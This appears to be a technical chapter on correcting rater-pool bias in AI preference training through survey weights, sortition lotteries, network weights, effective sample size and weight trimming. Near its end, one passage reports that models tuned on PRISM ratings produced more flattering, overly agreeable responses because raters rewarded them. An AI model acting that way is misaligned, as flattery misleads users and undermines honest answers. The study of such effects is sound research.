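A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet to discuss a policy question. As Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, but some groups, such as graduates, are overrepresented among those who accept. The organisers then draw a panel of fixed size from these volunteers, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Many panels may meet the quotas, so the organisers also need a rule for choosing among them.

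Older selection algorithms added people one at a time, trying to avoid choices that would break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In one pool of 1,727 volunteers for a panel of 110, the average chance was 6.4%, but the standard algorithm gave at least one person a chance of no more than 0.03%.

Flanigan and colleagues designed LEXIMIN to control those chances. Given a pool of volunteers, a panel size and quotas, it assigns a probability to each valid panel so that the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected is as high as possible. It then maximises the second-lowest chance without reducing the lowest, and so on. For the pool of 1,727, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

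There are too many valid panels to list, but a lottery over a small collection of them can be as fair as a lottery over all of them. LEXIMIN builds this collection by finding the fairest lottery over the panels it has so far, then searching for the valid panel that would help most and adding it. When the most helpful panel is already in the collection, no further panel can improve the lottery. The computation for the pool of 1,727 took 67 minutes on consumer hardware. LEXIMIN then draws one panel, and each volunteer's chance of selection can be calculated exactly from the panel probabilities.

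Sana and colleagues run this procedure on 1,394 raters from the PRISM dataset. They set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, using US population figures, and let each share vary by up to a tenth of its value. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members, so the average rater's chance of selection is about 10%. Raters who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" to a question are not covered by any quota for that trait.

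The researchers then use the lottery to train two models, one only on the comparisons of a single drawn panel and the other on everyone's comparisons, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. In their tests, the second model did slightly better than one trained on the unweighted pool. The quotas did not cover where raters lived. On the panel they drew to represent US adults, only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US sample, and 27 came from its UK sample.

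### Lottery weights and the average panel

Sana and colleagues multiply by the lottery probability instead of dividing by it because that probability describes the balanced panel the developer wants, not how people joined the pool.

For a panel of 10 A raters and 10 B raters, the chances of selection are 10/80, or 0.125, and 10/20, or 0.5, which again stand at 1 to 4. In general, if a panel of $k$ gives each group its population share of the seats and draws evenly within groups, a member of group $g$ has the chance

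$$q_g=\frac{k\,(M_g/M)}{n_g}=\frac{k}{n}\,w_g$$

which is the post-stratification weight times a constant. In the town, an A resident's chance of joining the pool and then the panel is 1.6% × 12.5%, and a B resident's is 0.4% × 50%. Both come to 0.2%. The lottery makes up exactly for the unequal recruiting, so its probabilities are already proportional to $1/p_i$.

The panel probabilities also show why these weights reproduce the expected loss of a randomly drawn panel. Let $\lambda(S)$ be the probability that the lottery draws panel $S$, which has $k$ members. Rater $i$'s chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include them:

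$$q_i=\sum_{S\,\ni\, i}\lambda(S)$$

In the expected loss, each $L_i$ appears once for every panel that includes rater $i$, so collecting the terms by rater gives

$$\sum_{S}\lambda(S)\,\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{pool}}L_i(\theta)\sum_{S\,\ni\, i}\lambda(S)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{pool}}q_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

Setting every $L_i$ to 1 shows that the $q_i$ add up to $k$. The right-hand side is therefore the self-normalised loss with weights $w_i=q_i$, which completes the proof.

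The proof works for any lottery over panels of fixed size, fair or not. It shows that the weights reproduce the average panel, but whether that panel resembles the population depends on the quotas. The equality applies only to the loss, so training one model on the weighted loss may not give the same model as training a separate model on each panel and averaging them.

### Different weights from the same totals

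Lottery weights and post-stratification weights agree when there is one trait but can differ greatly when there are several. The selection probabilities within any category add up to the average number of seats that category gets, which the quotas keep close to its population share. Lottery weights are therefore a form of calibration that allows small mismatches, but LEXIMIN uses its own rule to select among the possible weights.

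Suppose the panel of 20 must also have 8 members with a degree and 12 without. A raters with degrees are the most numerous in the pool and tend to have the lowest chance. Giving them more seats takes seats from B raters with degrees, and LEXIMIN stops where the two chances are equal, at 11.4%. One lottery that achieves this has two kinds of panel:

| Raters | In the pool | Panel drawn 6 times in 7 | Panel drawn 1 time in 7 | Chance of selection |
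|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, degree | 60 | 7 | 6 | 11.4% |
| A, no degree | 20 | 3 | 4 | 15.7% |
| B, degree | 10 | 1 | 2 | 11.4% |
| B, no degree | 10 | 9 | 8 | 88.6% |

Rescaled to average 1, these chances can stand next to the other weights for the same pool:

| Raters | Post-stratification | Raking | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, degree | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| A, no degree | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
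| B, degree | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| B, no degree | 3.00 | 3.64 | 4.43 |

Under all three sets of weights, the pool is half group A and 40% graduates. If preferences depend only on group, all three give a 45% share for response 1. The three estimates also match whenever group and education each shift the share by a fixed amount, because the result then depends only on the separate totals for group and education. If instead the four group B raters who chose response 1 all have degrees, the share is 43% with post-stratification, 40% with raking and 37% with LEXIMIN. The 43% figure is correct if the raters are typical of residents with the same group and education, because only post-stratification used the town's joint counts of group and education.

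LEXIMIN has the smallest weights furthest from zero and also the largest maximum, because raising the lowest chances does not limit the highest. This suits a citizens' assembly, where the concern is that some volunteers have almost no chance of serving. In preference training, ten people can account for 44% of the loss. LEXIMIN also rewards raters for misreporting their traits, since a B rater with a degree would raise their weight about sevenfold by claiming to have none.

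A later algorithm called Goldilocks controls both very low and very high selection probabilities. In the experiments in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), it was nearly as fair as LEXIMIN to the volunteers least likely to be selected, and nearly as resistant to manipulation as an algorithm that minimises the highest probability. The proof above would also hold for its lottery, so a developer could calculate the weights from its probabilities without changing anything else in the training.

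### Recruitment through networks

Sometimes there are no population totals to match. No census counts the members of an online subculture, and a project that finds raters through friends and forums tends to reach people with many contacts first. Public health researchers have the same difficulty with groups such as injecting drug users, and many use a method called respondent-driven sampling.

Lu, Bengtsson and colleagues (2010) describe respondent-driven sampling in *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method*. Researchers choose initial participants, usually 5 to 15, and give each about three coupons to pass on to acquaintances in the same population. Anyone who joins with a coupon gets coupons to pass on too, and participants receive a reward for taking part and for each person they recruit. Every participant also reports how many people they know in the population, a number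 called their degree.

The weights come from treating recruitment as a random walk, in which each participant picks one acquaintance at random. If acquaintance is mutual, a long walk reaches person $i$ with probability proportional to their degree $d_i$. When people appear in those proportions, the walk crosses every tie equally often in both directions, so the proportions stay as they are. The weight is therefore $1/d_i$, and the estimated share of the population that prefers response 1 is

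$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{prefers 1}}1/d_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}1/d_i}$$

This is a self-normalised estimate that uses degree, the number of people a resident knows, in place of the inclusion probability. If each A resident of the town knew 20 others and each B resident knew 5, a long walk would produce a pool that was 80% A. Weights of 1/20 for A and 1/5 for B would restore the even split, and nobody would need to count the groups.

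The method depends on assumptions that real recruitment often breaks. Lu and colleagues tested them by simulating recruitment among 16,082 gay men on a Nordic web community, where they knew everyone's traits and contacts. When ties were mutual and all the other assumptions held, samples of 500 had a bias below 0.1 percentage points on each of four traits, although a single estimate was typically off by about 4 points. When invitations instead followed the site's favourites lists, on which one member can list another who doesn't list them back, the bias rose to as much as 6 points for age and for county of residence. Many online platforms have such one-way ties. Computing correct weights for these networks requires a map of the whole network, which a sample doesn't provide. The risk of bias was also large when participants chose whom to invite by traits related to the outcome.

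Weighting by degree can even make estimates worse. Nesterko and Blitzstein (2018), in *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, simulated samples of 300 from networks of 1,000 and 3,000 people. The unweighted mean had lower bias and lower variance than the weighted estimate in every setting where people tended to know others like themselves. Weighting usually gave better estimates where people with higher values of the measured quantity had more contacts. The covariance formula from the previous section may explain this. In the first kind of network, people with very high or very low values had fewer contacts, so the chance of joining was probably almost unrelated to the outcome. For preference data, degree weights are worth using only if there is reason to think well-connected raters prefer different responses than other raters do.

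*Graph-Preference Learning*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, applies network weighting to preference training. When raters are linked by social, institutional, geographic or platform networks, standard training may learn the preferences of the best-connected groups. The method uses information about these links to weight each rater's feedback and aims to match a chosen target population. In experiments on simulated networks and on language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately and narrowed performance gaps between language groups. Simulated networks are easier to correct for because the researcher knows every link, while a developer with a real rater pool would usually know only the links that raters report or a platform records.

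## When weighting removes the bias and when it does not

Post-stratification, raking, propensity models and lotteries all make the rater pool resemble the population on the traits a developer has recorded. The developer wants the pool's average preferences to match the population's, and matching the traits achieves this only under two conditions, called invariance and overlap.

### Invariance and overlap

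*Invariance* means that within each weighting group, the people who became raters judge responses, on average, like the people who didn't. *Overlap* means that every group in the population has some raters. When both hold, the raters in each group give an unbiased estimate of that group's average loss, and the weights combine the groups in their population proportions.

When invariance fails, the earlier covariance formula gives the size of the error, applied this time within each group. As the pool grows, the post-stratified loss settles on

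$$L_{\text{pop}}+\sum_{g}\frac{M_g}{M}\,\operatorname{cov}_g\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\bar p_g},\,L_i\right)$$

where $\bar p_g$ is the average chance of joining in group $g$ and the covariance runs over the people in that group. Weighting removes the error that comes from having the wrong mix of groups. It does nothing about a link, inside a group, between what people prefer and whether they sign up.

In the town, 20% of group B prefer the secular reply (response 1). Suppose the B residents who sign up have views unusually close to A's, perhaps because the platform attracts secular people of every background, so that 8 of the 20 B raters, rather than 4, choose response 1. The unweighted share is now 64% and the weighted share is 55%, while the town's true share is 45%. The weights remove 9 of the 19 points of error, and the reward model still scores the wrong reply higher. The developer could not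 detect the problem from the data, because the weighted pool is exactly half A and half B.

Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose that on another prompt both groups in the town split evenly, but 16 of the 20 B raters who signed up prefer response 1. If the A raters also split evenly, the unweighted share is 56%, six points too high. The weights multiply the influence of the unrepresentative B raters by 2.5 and raise the share to 65%.

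If the pool has no B raters, overlap fails completely and every set of weights gives group A's 70%. The developer will at least notice, because post-stratification would have to divide by zero. A partial gap is harder to see. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 B residents have no internet access and only 5% of them prefer response 1, compared with 30% of the other 3,000. The rate for group B as a whole is still 20%, but an online platform recruits only from the B residents whose rate is 30%, so the weighted share is 50%. A developer who recorded internet access would find a group with no raters, but without that record the same error is a failure of invariance within group B.

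The two conditions trade off against each other. Weighting on more traits makes invariance more plausible, since people who share many traits are more likely to judge alike, but it also leaves more groups with no raters. Merging an empty group with its neighbour fills the gap but assumes that the two groups judge alike.

### Why a very small correlation matters

A developer can't test invariance with the pool alone, because the test needs the preferences of people who never joined. Survey researchers sometimes have an outside count to compare with, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 for analysing the errors they find. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise, let $R_i$ be 1 if person $i$ joined the pool, and let $n$ be the number of raters. Then

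$$\bar Y_{\text{pool}}-\bar Y_{\text{pop}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

The *data defect correlation* $\rho$ is the correlation between $R_i$ and $Y_i$ across the whole population. The square root reflects data quantity and shrinks as the pool includes more of the population. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of $Y_i$ measures the difficulty of the problem, since an average is harder to estimate when people differ more. The formula is exact for any sample, however people joined it.

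In the original example the three factors are 0.0303, 9.95 and 0.497, which multiply to the 15-point error. If raters joined at random, the correlation would typically be about $1/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.01 in the town and about 0.00006 in a country of 250 million. In that country, a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, produces a 16-point error on an evenly divided question even with 250,000 respondents.

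The formula also applies to weighted averages, but it uses the correlation between $Y_i$ and $w_iR_i$ and replaces $n$ with a smaller effective sample size. The more uneven the weights, the smaller this size. Weights therefore improve the estimate only if they reduce the correlation by enough to offset the loss in effective sample size.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to three surveys that asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination. The true figure comes from official counts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All the estimates in the table are weighted.

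| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Weights include education and race | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | No | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a sample of households | Yes | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post | Yes | 4.2 points |

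Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021, a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as a week of Delphi-Facebook data. By the same calculation, the town's 100 unweighted raters are about as accurate as 11 randomly chosen ones.

Household Pulse is the most useful case for anyone planning to weight raters. Its raw sample had far too many graduates, and weighting corrected this almost perfectly, yet the vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Within education and race groups, vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond or to report a vaccination. Politics and rural residence are plausible reasons, but the survey had no question about party, and its weights didn't account for whether people lived in rural or urban areas within a state.

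Axios-Ipsos was accurate mainly because of how it recruited its panel. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at that time. Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panellists who lacked them. Dropping the 21 offline respondents from that wave, which made overlap poorer, raised the estimate by half a point.

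*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), an objection from the Facebook survey's designers, agrees that the survey overestimated vaccination but points out that they built it to detect changes and compare places. By early May its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's, and by summer it would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well. The paper also shows that the data defect correlation can rise when nobody's behaviour towards the survey changes. In its model, half the population is half as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond, and the correlation grows because vaccination spreads. Finally, the formula counts every error as a sampling error. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfect random sample claim to be vaccinated, the formula would indicate a badly defective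 sample.

The defence based on rankings doesn't help preference training much. If every state's figure is too high by a similar amount, the states stay in the same order. But the reward model has to learn which side of 50% the population falls on for a single prompt, and an error of 10 points will reverse the result on many prompts where opinion is closely divided. The objection about measurement also applies to preference training, because raters sometimes give answers they don't mean. In addition, nobody can compute $\rho$ for a rater pool, because no agency counts how many people prefer a secular reply to a religious one.

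### Choosing what to weight on

In 2016, Pew Research Center surveyed online volunteers, who resemble crowdworkers more closely than the respondents to any of the vaccine surveys do. Three vendors supplied the volunteers, and all three had to fill the same demographic quotas. Pew drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 from the data and weighted each sample once on demographics alone and once on demographics plus party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. It repeated this procedure 1,000 times and compared the weighted results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys.

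Unweighted estimates missed the benchmarks by 8.4 percentage points on average. No weighting procedure brought the average below 6 points, so the best one removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the political variables to the demographic ones removed another 1.4 points, while the most elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3. Extra data barely reduced the bias. With raking on all the variables, going from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the bias at 6.3.

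The benefit also depended heavily on the subject. On questions about political engagement, the bias fell from 22.3 points to 19.4 with demographic weights and to 10.6 when the political variables were added. On questions about family composition the extra variables made little difference, and on personal finance they made the estimates slightly worse. A preference dataset covers at least as many subjects as Pew's questionnaire, so a single set of weights will probably correct the bias well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

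Pew's benchmarks mostly concern facts about people's lives, so the bias in judgements of chatbot replies could be larger or smaller than the bias Pew measured. Weighting also changed Pew's estimates of opinion. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act fell from 51% to 46% when Pew added the political variables.

Invariance that holds one year may also fail the next. Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment*, studied an annual poll on newspaper reading that combined online volunteers with a smaller random sample. They tested whether reading a given paper predicted that a respondent was a volunteer, after controlling for demographics and internet use, which it would not do if invariance held. One of the four reading habits was a marginal predictor in 2019, and two were strong predictors in 2020, although the quotas for volunteers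 hadn't changed. But the random sample had changed from telephone interviews alone to a mix of telephone and web, which may explain part of the result.

A developer could run the same test by giving a few hundred standard comparisons to both the rater pool and a small random sample, then comparing the answers within each weighting group.

### How much demographics explain

The error from a skewed trait depends on how strongly the trait predicts preferences. If the two groups in the town differed by 10 points instead of 50, the error would be 3 points instead of 15, and even perfect weights could correct only those 3 points.

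Most recent studies find that demographics predict individual ratings poorly. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them, and tested it on people it hadn't seen. Demographics helped considerably on American political opinions, where party affiliation is informative, but added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity. A sample of the person's other ratings improved predictions on all four large datasets. Short descriptions of the person's values, which another model inferred from those ratings, kept more than 70% of the useful information.

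Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reach a similar result for offensive language. In two of their four datasets, no rater trait had a clear effect of its own. In a third, the trait that mattered most consistently was how much importance raters placed on protecting the vulnerable. Their statistical model pushes small effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest demographic differences. It did find that some traits matter only for certain texts. For example, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. Such an effect can disappear when averaged over a whole dataset but still decide the result on particular prompts.

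Maurer and colleagues also took 4,309 raters who judged the same comments and split them at random into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both halves. Some of the mismatch must be chance, since an effect near the cut-off can pass in one half and miss in the other. Still, matching two groups of raters on recorded traits doesn't guarantee the same pattern of judgements.

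For many items, who the rater is hardly matters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets. The other 8% covers both demographics and unexplained error, so weighting raters would not change much.

Evidence on preferences between chatbot replies is mixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset, which has a median of six conversations per person, to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of raters in general raised it by 1.11 points. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original participants to try four models. These participants chose the first response of a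 model tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, and that of a model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time.

Tastes look more varied on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous responses. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates that a system choosing among ten models' responses would beat the best single model 54% of the time if it knew only the prompt, and 65% if it also knew the user's tastes. These figures are predictions from a statistical model of the votes, but they suggest that six conversations may be too few to reveal what a person likes.

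A skewed pool of raters can still cause bias. If demographics explain little of the disagreement between raters, demographic weights can remove only a small part of any bias. The rest depends on whether people's values and tastes affect their decision to become raters. On Arena they easily could, since people choose both to use the site and to vote.

### Other traits a developer could record

Politics and religion are obvious variables to add to the weighting for prompts that touch on them, as are moral attitudes for judgements of harm. Experience with AI is another candidate. Among the participants who returned for PRISM-X, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, so raters recruited a few years ago may represent today's users poorly even if their ages and education match.

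Asking people what they value in an AI system is of limited use. Their answers are stable, and 92% of the returning participants agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. But Chen and colleagues found that people who ranked a quality such as factuality highly did not, on average, give more weight to the text features meant to capture it, although they gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on that quality. The most influential feature was length, which the survey never mentioned. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less, so asking about concrete features would probably reveal more than asking about abstract priorities.

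Past choices could reveal a user's tastes directly. In a simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, 40 comparisons per user captured 58% of the benefit of fully knowing their tastes.

Weighting on any such trait also requires a population figure for it, and no census measures a liking for long answers. Jackson and colleagues describe taking the missing totals from the random sample. A developer could put the same questions, or the same 40 comparisons, to a random sample and rake the rater pool to the results. This works best for traits related to the preferences of interest. If the developer matched the pool on the comparison being estimated, the estimate would be the same as the random sample's, and the larger pool would add nothing.

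### Labels that no weight can repair

If a label doesn't record what the rater prefers, counting it more or less won't correct it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, each pair rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of the pairs. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, one rater scored two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Some of these answers come from people who have no opinion, and others from people who form one on the spot and reach a different one each time.

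Inconsistency of this kind does limited damage if it affects everyone equally, because random answers move every share towards 50% but not past it. It can do more damage if one group is less certain than the other. Suppose that half of the B raters in the original example answer at random. Their share for response 1 rises from 20% to 35%, the correctly weighted share rises from 45% to 52.5%, and the reward model scores the wrong response higher.

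Inconsistent raters can also score systematically higher or lower than consistent ones. In the data on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so weighting on those traits would not correct for it.

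How a question is asked also matters. Kirk and colleagues asked people to score four models and to rank them straight after the same conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Working conditions might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress shared by raters at the same company could shift their labels in one direction, though they have only proposed a test and report no data yet.

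Some errors would remain even if every person in the population rated every response. Participants in PRISM-X gave higher scores to responses that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, and the models tuned on PRISM ratings produced more such responses than the model they started from. If most of the population shares this weakness for flattery and agreement, a perfectly representative loss will reward those responses.

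## What weighting costs in precision and how to limit it

Even when invariance and overlap hold and every rater answers sincerely, weighting makes an estimate depend more on a few people. In the town, the 20 B raters carry half of the total weight. If two of them had chosen response 1 instead of response 2, response 1's weighted share would have risen by 5 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points if two A raters had made the same switch.

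### Effective sample size

Suppose that raters answer independently and that $Y_i$, again 1 for a rater who prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise, has the same variance $\sigma^2$ whatever the rater's weight. The variance of the weighted share is then

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

A plain average over $n$ randomly chosen raters has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The *effective sample size* is the $n$ at which these variances are equal:

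$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the town, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 80(0.625²) + 20(2.5²), or 156.25. The effective sample size is 10,000/156.25, so the 100 raters give the same precision as 64 equally weighted ones. The ratio $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, here 1.56, is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965. If the weights average 1, the design effect is 1 plus their variance.

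Because the formula squares the weights, large ones reduce precision disproportionately. A rater with a weight of 30, a size found in the surname survey, adds as much to the sum of squares as 900 raters with a weight of 1.

Weighting on more traits usually lowers the effective size further. When the developer in the example also matched education, post-stratification left an effective size of 55, raking 52 and the LEXIMIN lottery 43. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that an extra trait can never raise the effective size in large samples. In the example, the A raters had a common weight of 0.625, which post-stratification on education split into weights of 0.33 and 1.5 with the same average. Splitting a common weight this way always increases the sum of squares and so lowers the effective size.

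With lottery weights, the effective size is never less than the panel size $k$. The selection probabilities $q_i$ add up to $k$ and none exceeds 1, so their squares add up to at most $k$, which makes the effective size at least $k^2/k = k$. Sana and colleagues weighted 1,394 raters and used a panel size of 145, so their effective size must lie between 145 and 1,394. Their alternative, training on a single panel, always has an effective size of 145. They note that this can raise the variance, and that averaging over several panels could lower it again.

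### When weights and preferences are related

Kish's formula treats the weights as unrelated to the answers, but the developer chose these weights because A and B raters answer differently. For the town, the formula gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. Working it out from the variance within each group, with 80 A and 20 B raters, gives

$$\sqrt{0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.7\times0.3}{80}+0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.2\times0.8}{20}}\approx 0.052$$

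or 5.2 points. On this prompt the weighted pool is as precise as 93 random raters, not 64. A random sample would contain more A raters on some draws and more B raters on others, which adds to its error, whereas the weights hold the mix at exactly half and half. On a prompt where 45% of both groups prefer response 1, that advantage disappears. The standard error is then the full 6.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the unweighted pool, and the weights have removed no bias in return.

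Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, show that the formula follows from a statistical model and can serve as a conservative value for the true design effect. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, call the usual view that weighting lowers bias but raises variance "an oversimplification". Weighting on a trait that predicts the answers can reduce both. Even with 100 raters drawn at random from the town, weighting the groups so that each counts for half would cut the standard error from 5.0 to about 4.3 points.

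Their advice is to choose traits mainly for how well they predict the outcome, and only secondarily for how well they predict who responds. A trait that affects recruitment but not preferences, such as which freelance site a rater uses, might add a lot of variance without removing any bias.

Standard errors are also easy to get wrong because the weights vary from sample to sample. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes seven polls with identical designs from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The weighting factor for men, relative to women, ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each sample contained a different share of men. In a simulation based on a New York survey, the true standard error for one answer was 2.2 points. Ignoring the weights gave an estimate of 1.2, and two common shortcuts gave 1.9 and 2.5. A method that accounted for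 how the researchers built the weights gave 2.1.

### Many comparisons from the same rater

So far each rater has made one comparison. Real raters make many, and someone who dislikes long answers will show it again and again. Suppose each rater supplies $m$ comparisons, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the losses on any two comparisons by the same person. The variance of one rater's mean loss adds up $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

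$$\operatorname{Var}(L_i)=\frac{1}{m^2}\Big[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

If all $m$ comparisons were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect for clustering.

Sana and colleagues trained on 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, about 41 each. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 40(0.1), or 5, and the dataset would be worth about 11,500 independent comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from the same raters would raise that to only about 12,600, and further labelling by them could never raise it above 1,394/0.1, or 13,940. Doubling the number of raters, with 41 comparisons each, would double the original 11,500 to 23,000.

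The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. The actual value depends on what the model is learning, and is probably high for a general taste such as brevity and low for the facts of a particular question. A correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 1.4, and a correlation of 0.3 would give 13.

How a developer builds pairs can raise the correlation further. Sana and colleagues turned scores into comparisons by pairing all responses in the same turn that had different scores. Four responses with different scores give six pairs, but ranking response 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 4 already determines the other three.

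Clustering also reduces the precision a developer loses by giving every rater an equal vote. If comparisons were independent, the mean of one rater's 40 comparisons would have a quarter of the variance of the mean of another's 10, and counting the two equally would waste much of the busier rater's work. With $\rho=0.1$, the variances are $0.12\sigma^2$ and $0.19\sigma^2$, so much less is wasted.

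When every rater supplies the same number of comparisons, the design effects for weighting and clustering multiply. If the town's 100 raters each made 41 comparisons, the combined design effect would be 1.56 × 5, or 7.8, and the 4,100 comparisons would give about as much precision as 525 independent, equally weighted ones.

### Trimming the largest weights

The simplest way to recover precision is to cap the weights at some value $c$:

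$$\tilde w_i=\min(w_i,\,c)$$

*Trimming* here means capping weights. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022), a paper on comparing medical treatments across trials, calls this truncation. It uses "trimming" to mean discarding people altogether, and advises against that because it throws away information.

Capping group B's weight at 1.5 leaves total weights of 50 for group A and 30 for group B. The effective sample size rises from 64 to 84, but the estimated share for response 1 rises too, from 45% to 51%, and the reward model again prefers the wrong response. Any cap below 1.67 would have this result. The shift in the estimate is exactly

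$$-\,\frac{\sum_i (w_i-\tilde w_i)(Y_i-\bar Y_w)}{\sum_i \tilde w_i}$$

where $\bar Y_w$ is the fully weighted share. The cap removes 1 unit of weight from each of 20 raters whose average answer is 25 points below the weighted share, so the shift is 20(0.25)/80, or 6.25 points. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives a general bound of the same kind: the bias is at most the average of the weight removed from each person times that person's influence on the estimate. Capping is therefore harmless when the people with large weights answer like everyone else, but on such prompts the weights weren't needed in the first place.

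The tradeoff between bias and variance is usually judged by root-mean-square error, the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias. With 100 raters, the cap raises this error from 0.052 to 0.078. With 10 raters, 8 from A and 2 from B, it lowers the error slightly, from 0.163 to 0.159. Adding raters reduces the variance but not the bias, so on this prompt the cap helps only in pools of fewer than 13 raters.

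Whether capping helps depends on how far apart the groups are. If the town is about evenly divided, capping B's weight at 1.5 in a pool of 100 helps on prompts where the groups differ by less than about 24 points. In a pool of 1,000, it helps only where they differ by less than about 8 points. A reward model learns general tendencies from all its raters, even if few of them see any one prompt, so large preference datasets are probably more like the pool of 1,000 than the pool of 10.

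Fixed rules for choosing the cap take none of this into account. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulating consumer surveys with language models, raises the smallest weights to the 1st percentile and lowers the largest to the 99th. This would change nothing in the town, because a fifth of the raters share the largest weight. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) studies a harsher rule, which discards people with very low inclusion probabilities, and chooses the threshold by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error. The remaining bias is then usually too large to ignore, so an ordinary confidence interval around the trimmed estimate is centred in the wrong place.

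Trimming the weights may not reduce error enough to be worth the trouble. In simulations of treatment effects, *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024) found little difference in mean squared error between trimming at the best threshold and not trimming at all.

### Shrinking every weight

A cap changes only the largest weights. Raising all the weights to a power $\tau$ between 0 and 1 pulls them together more gradually:

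$$\tilde w_i=w_i^{\tau}$$

Raising the weights to a power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. Kimura and Hino trace this method to Shimodaira. They describe the full weights as unbiased but unstable in small samples, and the shrunken weights as more robust but biased. In the town, taking square roots reduces the ratio between B's and A's weights from 4 to 2. The effective size rises to 90 and the estimated share to 53%. Any power below about 0.71 reverses the ranking of the responses.

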